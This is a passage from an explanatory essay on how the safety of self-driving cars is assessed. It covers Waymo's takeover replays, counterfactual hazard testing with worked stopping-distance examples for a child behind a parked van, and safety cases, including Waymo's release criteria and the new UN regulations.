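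Nuro's engineers have added probabilities to the simulation itself. In *Fractional Collisions*, Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025) classify a conflict between two road users and identify who started it and who had to respond. They then find when the responder reacted and model a range of paths the responder might have taken, based on what people expect of each other in traffic. If one following driver in fifty would have been too distracted to stop behind the slowing car, the conflict can add a fiftieth of a collision to the total. Waymo's 2020 paper had suggested probabilistic outcomes as a possible improvement on its deterministic models, which Waymo said it had used for transparency and simplicity.

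### How far to trust a replay

Probabilities help only if the model of human behaviour is roughly right, and Waymo acknowledges how its own could be wrong. Some simulated collisions might never have happened, because the real person might have reacted better than the simulated one. In other cases the replay produced no contact, but a real driver might have been distracted and crashed.

Waymo's procedure treats these two errors unequally, because it models human behaviour only where the simulated car overlaps with somebody's recorded path. The model can cancel a contact or change its severity, but it can't reveal one that the first check missed. In the crosswalk example, the safety driver sped up and the pedestrian stayed on the sidewalk, perhaps because the car was plainly not going to stop. If the car had kept slowing, the pedestrian might have taken that as an invitation and stepped out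 just as the car moved off again. Since the pedestrian stands still throughout the recording, the replay shows no overlap, and nobody models what the pedestrian would have done. The 29 simulated contacts could therefore be an undercount.

The replays also depend on human judgment. One of the eight most severe events was a head-on collision with a car coming the wrong way at night. The replayed Waymo braked to a full stop, and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour. Waymo had assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react and would have stayed on the recorded path. This assumption seems reasonable, and it counted against Waymo, but the replay might have ended without a collision if Waymo had assumed an alert driver.

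Waymo's main defence of its models is that they have to cover only the few seconds after a takeover. A driver who sees a car stop ahead can do little in that time except brake or swerve, though the timing may vary, while nobody can predict what a stranger will do over the next minute. This argument is persuasive for emergencies but less so when a safety driver takes over early. If the safety driver sees the lights of a fire engine far down the road and takes the wheel half a minute before reaching it, a replay of a few seconds will show only the car driving along a clear street, and the takeover will look needless whether or not the car could have handled the fire engine.

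The replay also ends at the first impact, although a car may then be knocked into another lane and hit again. Waymo replies that in 99 percent of police-reported collisions between vehicles in comparable areas, and in 95 percent of the fatal ones, no later impact was worse than the first. Leaving out later impacts therefore hardly affects the number of events, but it matters more for the rare fatal crashes.

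A takeover replay at least starts from good data, because the car recorded the scene. When Waymo ran its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes, it had to work from police reports, and it acknowledged "methodological challenges" in relying on a single simulation of each crash.

The most direct test of the method would be to run the cars without a human and see whether they have as many contacts as the replays predict. Waymo's 2020 data allow a rough version of this test. The supervised driving produced 46 actual and simulated contacts in 6.1 million miles, a rate that predicts about half a contact in 65,000 driverless miles. The driverless cars had one, when another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. One contact is consistent with the prediction, but also with a rate several times higher or lower. Waymo also extended the driverless period to September 2020 to include this collision, which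 was honest but makes the comparison even less exact.

Another check uses recordings of ordinary human driving, where nobody interrupted the conflict and the real outcome is known. Roy-Singh and colleagues designed their method to work with these recordings as well as with data from automated cars, so its predictions can be compared with what happened. However, this is a developer's work on its own method, not an independent replication. Even if the predictions matched the outcomes for human drivers, the simulated car might not behave as the real one does.

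Outsiders can do little to check Waymo's replays. The company invites other researchers to review its events and mileages, and it published diagrams of the 11 events that were most severe or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. But its behaviour models are proprietary, and rerunning a takeover would require the sensor logs and the software version the car was using at the time. Outside checks are probably most needed for the thousands of replays in which Waymo found no contact, because a mistake there would not show up in the published results. A company that wants to put its cars on the road without drivers has an interest in finding that a takeover was needless, even if its engineers are sincere.

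Templeton (2017), in *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports*, thought it would be worthwhile to make every company report the takeovers that had prevented accidents, but he doubted that the law could require them all to have a good enough simulator. He saw more promise in federal guidelines that called on companies to hand over their sensor logs after an incident, since independent parties might then replay the incidents in their own simulators.

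Even a perfect simulator run by an independent laboratory could replay only takeovers that happened. Suppose Waymo had replayed 100,000 takeovers for ten seconds each at 30 miles per hour. The simulated driving would total about 8,300 miles, or roughly one mile for every 730 that the cars drove. For all the other miles, anyone who relies on replays has to treat the lack of a takeover as a sign that the car was driving safely.

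## The view that a drive should be tested against hazards that did not occur

On this view, engineers should also examine the miles in which nobody took over, using the car's logs to work out which hazards the car could have handled. An uneventful drive counts in the car's favour only if the car could have handled the hazards that a careful driver allows for.

### A child eight metres ahead

Suppose a child comes out from behind a parked van into the path of a car 8 metres away. The car needs 0.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 8 metres per second per second. It stops in time if

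*v·t* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*,

where *v* is the car's speed, *t* its response time, *a* its braking rate and *d* the distance to the child. The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the distance it needs to brake to a halt.

At 15 miles per hour (6.7 metres per second), the car covers 3.4 metres before braking and 2.8 metres while braking, so it stops about 1.8 metres short of the child. At 25 miles per hour (11.2 metres per second), it uses up 5.6 metres before braking and needs another 7.8, but only 2.4 remain. Its speed on impact is

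√(*v*² − 2*a*(*d* − *v·t*)),

or about 21 miles per hour. This formula holds when the car starts braking before contact but cannot stop. Above about 36 miles per hour, the car would reach the child before it had begun to brake and would hit at full speed.

If no child appears, the log records no contact and no takeover for either drive. But this car can stop within 8 metres only if it is travelling at about 18 miles per hour or less, and the log shows that it was going that slowly in only one of the two drives.

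The result depends on the inputs. With a response time of one second, the slower car also hits the child, at about 11 miles per hour. If the child appears 14 metres ahead, even the faster car stops. Engineers can measure the response time and the braking on a test track, but somebody has to choose how far ahead the child appears.

Clearance, like speed, can reveal a limit. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes tests of Autoware, an open-source driving system, with a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane. Autoware passed without a collision, but in 84 of the 252 runs it drove past the vehicle without stopping, and in the tightest case it left a gap of about 24 centimetres. If somebody in the stopped vehicle had opened a door, a collision would have been more likely in the runs with the smallest gaps than in those that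 left more than two metres.

### The counterfactual safety margin

An engineer can make a hazard gradually worse until the car crashes, instead of choosing one hazard. Zanardi, Censi and colleagues, from ETH Zurich and the reinsurer Swiss Re, use this idea in *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles’ Riskiness* (2023). They define the counterfactual safety margin as the smallest departure from normal behaviour by other road users that would cause a collision.

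The method starts from an episode, which is a recorded stretch of driving with the movements of everyone in it. The evaluator picks a kind of misbehaviour and an intensity for it, written λ, where zero gives back the original episode. A simulator reruns the episode at rising intensities, many times at each one if chance plays a part, and the evaluator notes how often the car collides. The margin is the smallest λ for which

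P(collision at intensity λ) > ε,

where ε is a small threshold that stops one freak run from deciding the result. If the car gets through the whole range, its margin is larger than the highest intensity tested.

Zanardi and colleagues use five kinds of misbehaviour by other drivers: they become more aggressive, look away from the road for longer, ignore stop signs and red lights more often, react later, or notice the car only when it is close. For example, if the driver behind could have looked away for two seconds in one episode without hitting the car, but for only half a second in another, the car had less margin in the second episode.

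Outsiders can use the method without the car's software, which Waymo's replays require. They first assume that the car would have followed its recorded path whatever other road users did, which gives a lower bound on the margin. Then they have a computer search for the best evasive action the car could have taken, which gives an upper bound. The true margin lies between the two, provided the real software does better than ignoring the danger.

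The experiments used simulated drivers in CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenarios. Over 100 episodes, collisions became more likely on average as the misbehaviour grew, although in a few cases a very strong disturbance prevented a crash. Zanardi and colleagues also impaired the simulated driver, either by delaying what it saw by 0.2 seconds or by hiding everything more than 10 metres away. Both impaired versions had smaller margins than the original, as expected.

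Another comparison tested the same driver in 100 faster and 100 slower episodes, divided at an average starting speed of 12 metres per second. The margins hardly differed, but the predicted injuries were clearly worse in the faster set. Anyone who looked only at the margin would have rated fast roads about as safe as slow ones.

These results show that the measure can distinguish a good driver from a deliberately impaired one, but not that it predicts crashes on real roads. Zanardi and colleagues say the method still needs a rigorous statistical treatment. The method also changes only the behaviour of road users who were in the recording. Nobody else was recorded on the street with the parked vans, so an engineer who wants to test for a hidden child has to add the child.

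### Turning recorded traffic into conflicts

Recent research automates both kinds of change. *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) looks for the one road user whose behaviour kept a recorded scene safe, such as a driver who waited at a junction, and simulates what might have happened if that driver had not waited. At crossings, the program favours road users who were moving fast relative to the car and would have reached the same point as the car at nearly the same time. It then changes the chosen road user's path to bring the two together, while a model trained on real traffic predicts how everyone else would react.

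CounterScene produced a collision in 22.7 percent of cases over 8 to 10 seconds, compared with 12.3 percent for CCDiff, which Jing and colleagues treat as the strongest earlier method. STRIVE, another method, reached 15.3 percent but strayed further from the recorded movements. CounterScene's advantage did not fully hold in a second collection of drives, where CCDiff was well ahead after three seconds and the two tied at 40.2 percent after seven.

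A high rate here means that the program succeeded at creating conflicts, and is little evidence of how well any car drives. Jing and colleagues also kept only the most dangerous of 16 attempts at each scene, so 22.7 percent is not the chance of a crash on the road.

*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) inserts pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles behind obstructions in traffic recorded by Waymo's cars. The program controls the time between when the hazard comes into view and when a reference car would hit it, so an engineer can test the same conflict with one, two or three seconds of warning.

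When the warning increased from one second to three, a planner called PDM-Closed went from colliding with cyclists in 59.1 percent of cases to 5.5 percent. LatentDriver, a planner that learned from recorded driving, collided more often with the longer warning. In 29 of the cyclist situations, it avoided a crash with one second of warning but crashed with three. It was typically about a second ahead of the reference car, so it probably avoided those crashes by getting past before the cyclist arrived. A test with only one second of warning would have counted these cases as successes, even though LatentDriver typically did not brake at all when it had three seconds.

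### Which hazards count

The main objection to testing a drive against hazards that did not occur is that any driver would crash if certain hazards were added. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by traffic, which cannot escape if another car swerves into it. A test that allowed every imaginable hazard would fail every car and every human, so it could not distinguish safe drivers from dangerous ones.

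The difficulty arises even with ordinary hazards. Laughter (2026), in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, took 745,540 frames of cars following one another on an expressway in Nanjing and asked what would have happened if the car in front had suddenly braked. In the central case, the leader brakes at 6 metres per second per second, and the follower responds after one second by braking equally hard. The cars would have collided in 14.7 percent of the frames, at a median closing speed of about 12 miles per hour. Time-to-collision, a common measure that assumes both cars keep their present speed, gave little warning, since frames classed as safe by this measure produced a collision almost as often.

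One could conclude that people follow too closely, or that the assumed hazard is harsher than they need to allow for. The calculation can't show which is right. If both cars travel at the same steady speed and brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by the distance the follower covers before reacting. Every driver less than a second behind therefore fails if the assumed reaction time is one second, but many of them pass if it is half a second. For this reason, Laughter treats these values as assumptions and varies them.

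Crash records are a less arbitrary source of hazards. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, started from 143 real crashes between passenger cars in China. Zhou used their most common features to build a rear-end conflict with 60,480 variations of speed, distance and braking, then searched for the variations most dangerous to Apollo, Baidu's driving system. The search covered 84 percent of the safety-critical variations.

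Such a conflict is realistic, but the selection leaves out other hazards. Something blocked a driver's view in 32 of the 143 crashes, but the test took place on a straight, dry road in daylight, with a clear view because most crashes had no such obstruction. Zhou had already excluded pedestrians by keeping only crashes between cars.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, then at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, look to the law instead. In their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, they interpret the legal duty of care as a set of mathematical rules. Under these rules, a car must never cause an accident and must be careful enough to make up for the "reasonable" mistakes of others, but it need not survive everything that others might do.

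The engineering association IEEE took a similar approach in its standard 2846, which sets out a minimum set of assumptions that developers must consider about how other road users behave. The standard limits these to what experience makes "reasonably foreseeable", rather than having a car assume that people could jump into the road at a moment's notice (IEEE, *Overview of P2846*, 2022). IEEE (2024) added a recommended practice for choosing and checking values for the assumptions. Those values matter because the top speed assumed for a pedestrian, for example, determines which pedestrians the car has to be ready for.

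A child behind a parked van is surely foreseeable, and a Waymo's collision with a child in Santa Monica shows the danger is real. It is harder to say how much the car must do about it. In *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) point out that the standard European crash-avoidance test has the child emerge at 5 kilometres per hour, while even young children can run twice as fast. German law lets drivers trust most adults, but not children, to obey the traffic rules.

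According to Graubohm and colleagues, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety sets two conditions for clearing a car of responsibility when it hits a pedestrian who had been hidden. The car must stop accelerating once the pedestrian is visible, and its average speed from then until the collision must be lower than the pedestrian's. The car that passed the van at 25 miles per hour would fail the second condition, because it averages about 24 miles per hour over the last 8 metres, compared with about 6 for a running child.

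The second condition might require a car to pass parked vehicles at less than 10 kilometres per hour, even when nobody is in sight. Yet Mobileye's own documents describe slowing down for every possible hidden pedestrian as too defensive. Graubohm and colleagues find these positions hard to reconcile. They also criticise a European rule that requires a car to slow by at least 20 kilometres per hour before hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstruction. No car can do that if the pedestrian appears close enough, and the faster car in the van example slows by only about 7 kilometres per hour.

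Graubohm and colleagues conclude that developers should not settle such assumptions alone, because the choice determines how much risk pedestrians bear. This seems right, since even after using physics to calculate which children a car could stop for at a given speed, people still have to decide how many of those children it must be able to stop for.

### Whether a different plan would have avoided the crash

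Another way to narrow the set of hazards is to discard crashes that no driver could have avoided. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Castro and colleagues (2020) run a simulation until the car crashes, then rewind it by two seconds and try up to 100 other settings of the same planner. If none of them prevents the crash, a separate program trained to avoid collisions takes over. If the car still crashes, they call the crash unavoidable.

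In one set of 15,000 simulated runs through a crossing, the planner crashed 235 times. Different settings would have avoided 102 of those crashes, and the separate program avoided another 53. The remaining 80 were classed as unavoidable. Some of these were absurd cases in which another car left its course and drove straight at the tested one. One of the avoidable crashes exposed a real flaw, which was that the tested car's field of attention was too narrow. When the car in front stopped in the middle of a turn, the tested car braked, then sped up again and hit it from behind. The planner was simple and had a top speed of 2 metres per second, so the counts can't be applied to real cars, but a developer could use the same procedure on a better planner.

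Whether a simulation shows that a crash was avoidable depends on how early it starts. In the earlier example, the car passes the van at 25 miles per hour and hits the child about 0.7 seconds after the child appears. If the rerun starts when the child appears, braking can't prevent the collision. If it starts two seconds before impact, the car has about 1.3 seconds to slow down before the child comes into view. Moderate braking, at 3 metres per second per second, would bring it below 18 miles per hour in that time. Starting the rerun too late would hide the car's real mistake, which was approaching the van too fast.

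Ma and colleagues deal with this by testing each conflict from two starting points. They first search up to 1,316 manoeuvres for one that would have worked after the hazard came into view. If they find none, they ask whether one would have worked had the obstruction been transparent, so that the car could have acted earlier. When they repeated the test with a reference car that drove 20 percent slower, about half of the pedestrian and cyclist conflicts that had required earlier action could be resolved after the hazard appeared. The drives had been uneventful in the original recordings.

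The search also helps show when the blocked view does not fully explain a crash. PDM-Closed had 56 collisions with hidden hazards that it avoided when it could see through the obstruction. In 35 of them, a safe manoeuvre was still possible after the hazard appeared, so PDM-Closed had time to act and did not use it well. The search does have an unfair advantage, because it is given everyone's future movements.

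### Planning for a pedestrian nobody can see

A car that brakes only after it detects a child will sometimes stop too late, so its planner has to respond to places where a child might be. Graubohm and colleagues propose that the car treat every space large enough to hide a person as if somebody there were about to cross. It works out how soon that person could reach its path and limits its speed so that it could still stop. They found that cars following this rule would drive at "dramatically reduced speeds" even without worst-case assumptions.

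*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a more flexible method called contingency planning. The car drives as if the road ahead were clear, but only while a fallback plan, in this case full braking, would keep it safe if the hidden space were occupied. In a simulation with a stationary vehicle behind the crest of a hill, a planner that accounted only for visible objects could not stop in time, while the planner with a fallback slowed down before the crest.

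Pedestrians are harder to plan for than vehicles. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) assumes that hidden vehicles will stay in their lanes, and acknowledges that risk is hard to estimate reliably once pedestrians are involved. A pedestrian can stop halfway across the road or turn back. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) includes both in its simulated tests, along with pedestrians who hesitate, suddenly speed up, or rush out when the car is already close.

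Caution also slows the car, and results from Ma and colleagues give some idea of how much. They tested several planners in 61 pedestrian conflicts for which they had found no safe manoeuvre once the pedestrian was visible. The table shows how often three simple planners hit the pedestrian, and how far they typically travelled in four seconds when there was no pedestrian.

| Planner | Collisions | Distance in 4 seconds |
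|---|---|---|
| Responds only to what it sees | 100% | 40.9 m |
| Same planner, driving more slowly | 11.6% | 23.9 m |
| Same planner, imagining hidden hazards | 23.7% | 17.1 m |

Driving slowly did better on both measures than imagining hidden pedestrians, which suggests that the more elaborate planner was cautious in the wrong places. With hidden vehicles, the planner that imagined hazards at least covered more ground than the slow one. The low collision rates also make both cautious planners look better than they are, because a slow car may arrive after the pedestrian has gone. Ma and colleagues counted only 6.1 percent of the slow planner's runs as full successes.

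Developers who want to teach this caution need examples in which nothing happens. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) pairs each scenario in which a pedestrian emerges with a twin in which nobody does. The expert driver that the software learns from slows down in both and drives identically until the pedestrian appears, because a driver approaching a parked van cannot know whether someone will emerge. An engineer can therefore learn something from an ordinary log, without simulating a pedestrian, by checking whether the car slowed as it approached parked vans.

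### How likely the child is

A list of the hazards a car would fail to avoid doesn't show how dangerous the car is. In the stopping example, one car stops in time and the other hits the child, but this result depends on the child appearing 8 metres ahead. Suppose instead that a child is equally likely to step into the road at any moment, whatever the traffic, and stays there. A car cannot stop in time if the child appears less than *t* + *v*/(2*a*) seconds before the car would have reached that spot at its current speed. This window lasts about 0.9 seconds at 15 miles per hour and 1.2 seconds at 25.

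The faster car would therefore hit about 30 percent more children, at an average of about 20 miles per hour instead of 13. Slowing down prevents some collisions, but under these assumptions most of its benefit comes from making the rest less severe, which the single test at 8 metres does not show.

The comparison works without knowing how often children step out, because that frequency is the same for both cars. But if the cars fail different tests, we need to know how often each hazard occurs and how much harm it would do. For example, one car might pass parked vans too fast but keep a long gap behind other traffic, while another passes the vans slowly but follows too closely to stop if the car in front brakes hard. If hard braking is a thousand times more common than a child running out, the second car will probably have far more collisions, most of them minor, and the first will have a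 few that could kill.

Zanardi and colleagues make the same point about their safety margin. It can rank drives by how little it would have taken to cause a crash. An evaluator who also knew how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs could weight it accordingly and relate the result to actual risk. They suggest getting these frequencies from insurance claims and from self-driving cars' recordings of other people's driving.

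Insurance claims are a poor guide to how often children step out from behind parked vehicles, because they include only the children who were hit. A fleet's own recordings would be better, because they also include children who step out well ahead of the car or just after it has passed. By counting all of these, a company could estimate how often children emerge on a given kind of street, even if none of its cars had ever had to brake for one. It will also need this figure for its safety case.

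## The view that readiness needs an argued safety case

A figure for how often children step into the road is of little use until someone combines it with the car's speed, its response time and the harm a collision would cause. On this view, a company has to set out that reasoning in a safety case and defend each step before its first driverless trip, when it has no driverless record.

One practical reason for wanting the argument before deployment is that deaths are rare. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the American rate as about one death for every 74 million miles driven, at a time when robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each. A company that relied on its own death rate would have to run driverless cars for years before it could tell whether they were safe enough to deploy. Takeover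 counts, replays and tests with added hazards are available sooner and can all go into a safety case, but the company has to explain what each one supports.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a claim about the whole service, for example that a company's cars carry passengers in Phoenix without unreasonable risk. The company divides this into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test. The evidence can include track results, driving logs and engineering analyses, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims.

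If a car stops for a child-sized dummy in all of 50 track tests, the results support a claim about braking on that track. To extend the claim to city streets, the company must also argue that the dummy moves like a child and looks like one to the sensors, and that rain or low sun would not change the result. A critic can reject this argument without disputing any of the test results.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) recounts how other industries used safety cases before carmakers did, often after disasters such as the one on the Piper Alpha oil platform. For self-driving cars, the main reference is UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023. It defines a safety case as specific to a given use in a given environment. The standard lists the topics a company must at least consider but doesn't prescribe the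 form of the argument, so two companies can both follow it and produce cases that are hard to compare.

"Safe" in this setting means the absence of unreasonable risk, a phrase that also appears in American vehicle law. Under ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards. No measurement can determine that, so a company has to say how much risk it will accept and defend that choice.

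### How Waymo builds its case

Favarò and colleagues, all at Waymo, describe how the company writes its safety case but do not publish the case itself. They sort hazards by source. Some come from the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot left by sensor placement. Others come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to people, or from running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car. One remedy they describe is a driving policy that limits speed where something blocks the view.

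Waymo sets an acceptance criterion that the software has to meet for each test method. In its safety case, it then argues that the criterion is reasonable and, separately, that credible evidence shows the car meets it. Separating these claims is useful because a car can pass a test that was too easy. Waymo lays out the reasoning in a table with columns for context, argument, evidence, limitations and counterarguments. Under counterarguments, it has to name the alternatives it rejected and explain why.

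One of the methods, collision avoidance testing, puts the software into simulated conflicts that other road users start. Waymo compares the software's performance with that of NIEON, a reference model of a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. To pass, the software must do at least as well as the model in each group of scenarios. Since the test covers only conflicts started by others, the safety case needs other evidence about conflicts that the car starts.

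In *Safe to Deploy* (2025), Waymo announced twelve criteria that it uses before each release and claimed that no other company had shared its safety processes in such detail. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) set out the criteria in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. Five of the criteria apply most directly to a child in the road.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance testing | How the car compares with a reference driver in conflicts that others start |
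| Predicted collision risk | Actual and simulated collisions per million miles, by severity, against an adjusted human rate |
| Vulnerable road users | Notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | How well testing covers foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones still turn up |
| Field safety | New risks that appear in service, with the option of suspending it |

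The other seven cover areas such as cybersecurity, traffic rules and cars that stop where they shouldn't. Waymo does not combine the twelve into a score, because it thinks risks this different can't yet be added up in a fully numerical way. The specialists responsible for each method report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as a cap on mileage or a gradual city-by-city rollout. No criterion formally outranks the others, though a single event has blocked a release. The board can therefore respond to problems that a formula would miss, but an outsider can't work out from the twelve results what it should have decided.

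Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has also published the structure and topics of its safety case. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) offers a more numerical approach, with a traffic-jam system as its example. At each level of injury *x*, the system must satisfy

*k*ₛ · λ(*x*, system) < λ(*x*, human),

where λ is the average frequency of injuries at that level and *k*ₛ is a multiplier. If *k*ₛ is 2, the system must injure people less than half as often as human drivers do. The condition applies at every level, so a company cannot offset more severe injuries with fewer minor ones.

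The framework excludes a collision if someone else's misconduct caused it and the system could not have prevented it. As with the reruns of simulated crashes, judging whether the system could have prevented a collision requires considering how the car approached the situation as well as how it braked.

### Which regulators require one

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules adopted the first such rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They consist of a UN Regulation on approving vehicles, which the database GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185, and a Global Technical Regulation, which gives its signatories a framework for their own rules.

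Both require a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the draft set no single performance figure that every car must reach. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, manufacturers must submit claims, arguments and evidence, and show that their simulations and track tests are credible. They must also run an auditable safety management system and report serious occurrences in service. The vote in June did not by itself oblige any company to do this, because the rules take effect only through the countries that apply them. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed the texts as a beginning and warned against treating them as a definitive validation of the technology.

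California requires a safety case from companies that apply to deploy driverless cars. In 2021 Waymo proposed that federal regulators also start from detailed safety cases, which manufacturers would certify themselves. Existing European rules have the same goal. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found that both UN Regulation 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and take human driving as the baseline.

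In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in 2022 that a vehicle could qualify through international approval or by showing at least an equivalent level of safety. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves the detailed requirements for authorisation to regulations, which therefore determine whether a British applicant must submit a safety case.

### One branch in full: children who enter the road

Suppose a company claims that its driverless cars will seriously injure fewer than five children who enter the road per billion miles driven. All the numbers in this example are invented. A real company would have to justify its limit, perhaps using the injury record of human drivers on the same streets.

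The engineers first define the hazard, counting a conflict whenever a child enters the car's path less than three seconds before the car would have reached that spot. Then they list the variants, since a car may handle one and fail another. A child may run out from behind a van, step off the pavement in full view, roll down a driveway on a scooter, or follow another child for whom the car has just braked. Once in the road, the child may stop, turn back or fall. The engineers will probably find variants they hadn't thought of in crash records and the fleet's own recordings.

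The engineers next estimate exposure from the fleet's recordings. They separate the conflicts by place and time, because a citywide average would hide a rise in conflicts during the half hour when a school lets out.

The company must also say how the car should behave before any child is visible. In this example, the car must pass parked vehicles at no more than 15 miles per hour near schools at the start and end of the school day, 20 on other residential streets in daylight, and 25 elsewhere. It must slow down before it draws level with a van. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman criticises Waymo's NIEON model for considering only what a driver does once the conflict is in view. The company therefore needs separate evidence that its cars slow down in time.

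The engineers can estimate the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all these measures, with the method in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025). For each scenario, they multiply the exposure by the probability of a crash and by the crash's consequences, then add up the results. If the car responds in half a second and brakes as in the earlier stopping example, it cannot stop in time when the child appears less than 0.92 seconds ahead at 15 miles per hour, 1.06 seconds at 20, or 1.20 seconds at 25. If children are equally likely to appear at any point in the three seconds and then stay in the road, the car hits 31, 35 and 40 percent of them at those speeds.

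The table applies this to a billion miles of driving.

| Place and time | Million miles | Conflicts | Collisions | Chance of serious injury | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near schools, start and end of school day | 20 | 40 | 12 | 5% | 0.6 |
| Other residential streets, daylight | 300 | 60 | 21 | 10% | 2.1 |
| Everywhere else | 680 | 10 | 4 | 15% | 0.6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 110 | 37 | | 3.3 |

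The estimate of 3.3 is below the limit of five, but it depends heavily on the inputs. The streets near schools account for 2 percent of the miles and a third of the collisions. If the cars drove at 25 miles per hour there, with the higher chance of serious injury at that speed, the total would rise to 5.1 and the claim would fail. The total would also reach the limit if children stepped out 50 percent more often than the engineers estimated. If the car needed a full second to respond, the total would be 4.9 before allowing for harder impacts.

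The engineers need different evidence for each of these inputs. On a test track, they can pull a child-sized dummy out from behind a van and measure how quickly the car responds in rain, at dusk and in low sun. In simulation, they can cover far more variants, including those too awkward to stage, but they should first check that the simulator reproduces the track results. Only road data can show how often children step out and how fast the cars pass parked vehicles. The chance of serious injury at each speed has to come from research on past collisions.

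Some of these inputs will turn out to be wrong, so before launch the company should write down what evidence from the road would make it withdraw the claim.

| Assumption | Evidence before launch | Signal that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Children enter the road as often as estimated | Recordings from supervised driving | Half as many conflicts again over a school term |
| The car responds within half a second | Track tests and simulation | Slower responses when cars brake for real children |
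| The car keeps to the set speeds | Logs from supervised driving | More than 1 percent of passes above the limit |
| The list of variants is nearly complete | Crash records, recordings and simulation | A near miss of a kind not on the list |

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* calls for this kind of monitoring, in which the company watches for departures from its model of the car and its surroundings. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a similar check of whether performance in service matches the figures behind the approval. The company should also decide in advance how to respond to each signal. It might lower the speed limit, keep its cars away from schools at certain hours, or suspend the service.

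### Reconstructed crashes as a source of rare events

A fleet may drive for years without meeting the kind of conflict that kills someone, but police files record many such conflicts. Engineers can use these files to reconstruct a fatal crash and simulate what the automated car would have done in place of one of the drivers. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) did this for Waymo in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*. They started with all 107 fatal crashes recorded from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, part of Waymo's service area, and could use 72 of them.

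An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who the client was or what the reconstructions were for. Waymo then replaced one driver at a time with its February 2021 software. A car that kept to the speed limit might have reached the junction later than the original driver and missed the crash by luck, so Waymo adjusted the timing so that the two vehicles would still collide unless the software acted to avoid it. The other road user took no evasive action. Waymo ran each case five times and counted the worst result.

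Scanlon and colleagues distinguish the initiator, whose unexpected move began the conflict, from the responder, who had to react to it. The distinction is separate from legal fault.

| Role taken by Waymo's software | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The initiator result is not very surprising, because those drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lane or turned across traffic, and the software avoided the crashes by driving normally. The responder result is more informative. In 20 of the 32 crashes it avoided in that role, the software didn't need to brake hard or swerve, which suggests that it reacted early. In the four crashes it made less severe, someone turned left across its path, and in the three it left unchanged, another vehicle hit it from behind.

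The software avoided a collision in all ten responder cases where the other party was a pedestrian. But a car that failed one such case in fifteen on average would still avoid all ten about half the time. The reconstructions mostly left out surrounding traffic, so the simulated car might have seen a pedestrian who was hidden behind a parked van in the real crash. The study therefore offers little support for a claim about children behind vans.

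Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge limits beyond their reliance on police reports and a single version of each crash. They assumed typical sensor performance, and some crashes at junctions were avoided so narrowly that they could have happened. They compared the software with the people who had crashed, and an attentive driver might have avoided many of the same collisions. Their sample also contains only crashes that humans caused or failed to avoid. It omits situations that humans handle easily but software gets wrong, because these produce no police reports.

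Waymo has since put more weight on a broader programme, described in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). The programme draws on crash records, recordings of ordinary human driving and conflicts from Waymo's own testing. Waymo uses the NIEON model as the standard instead of the drivers who crashed. The 2025 criteria add the check on how often new high-severity situations still appear. A reconstructed crash can supply a scenario for either, but Waymo still has to estimate how often its own cars would encounter it.

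### Why a lower average is not enough

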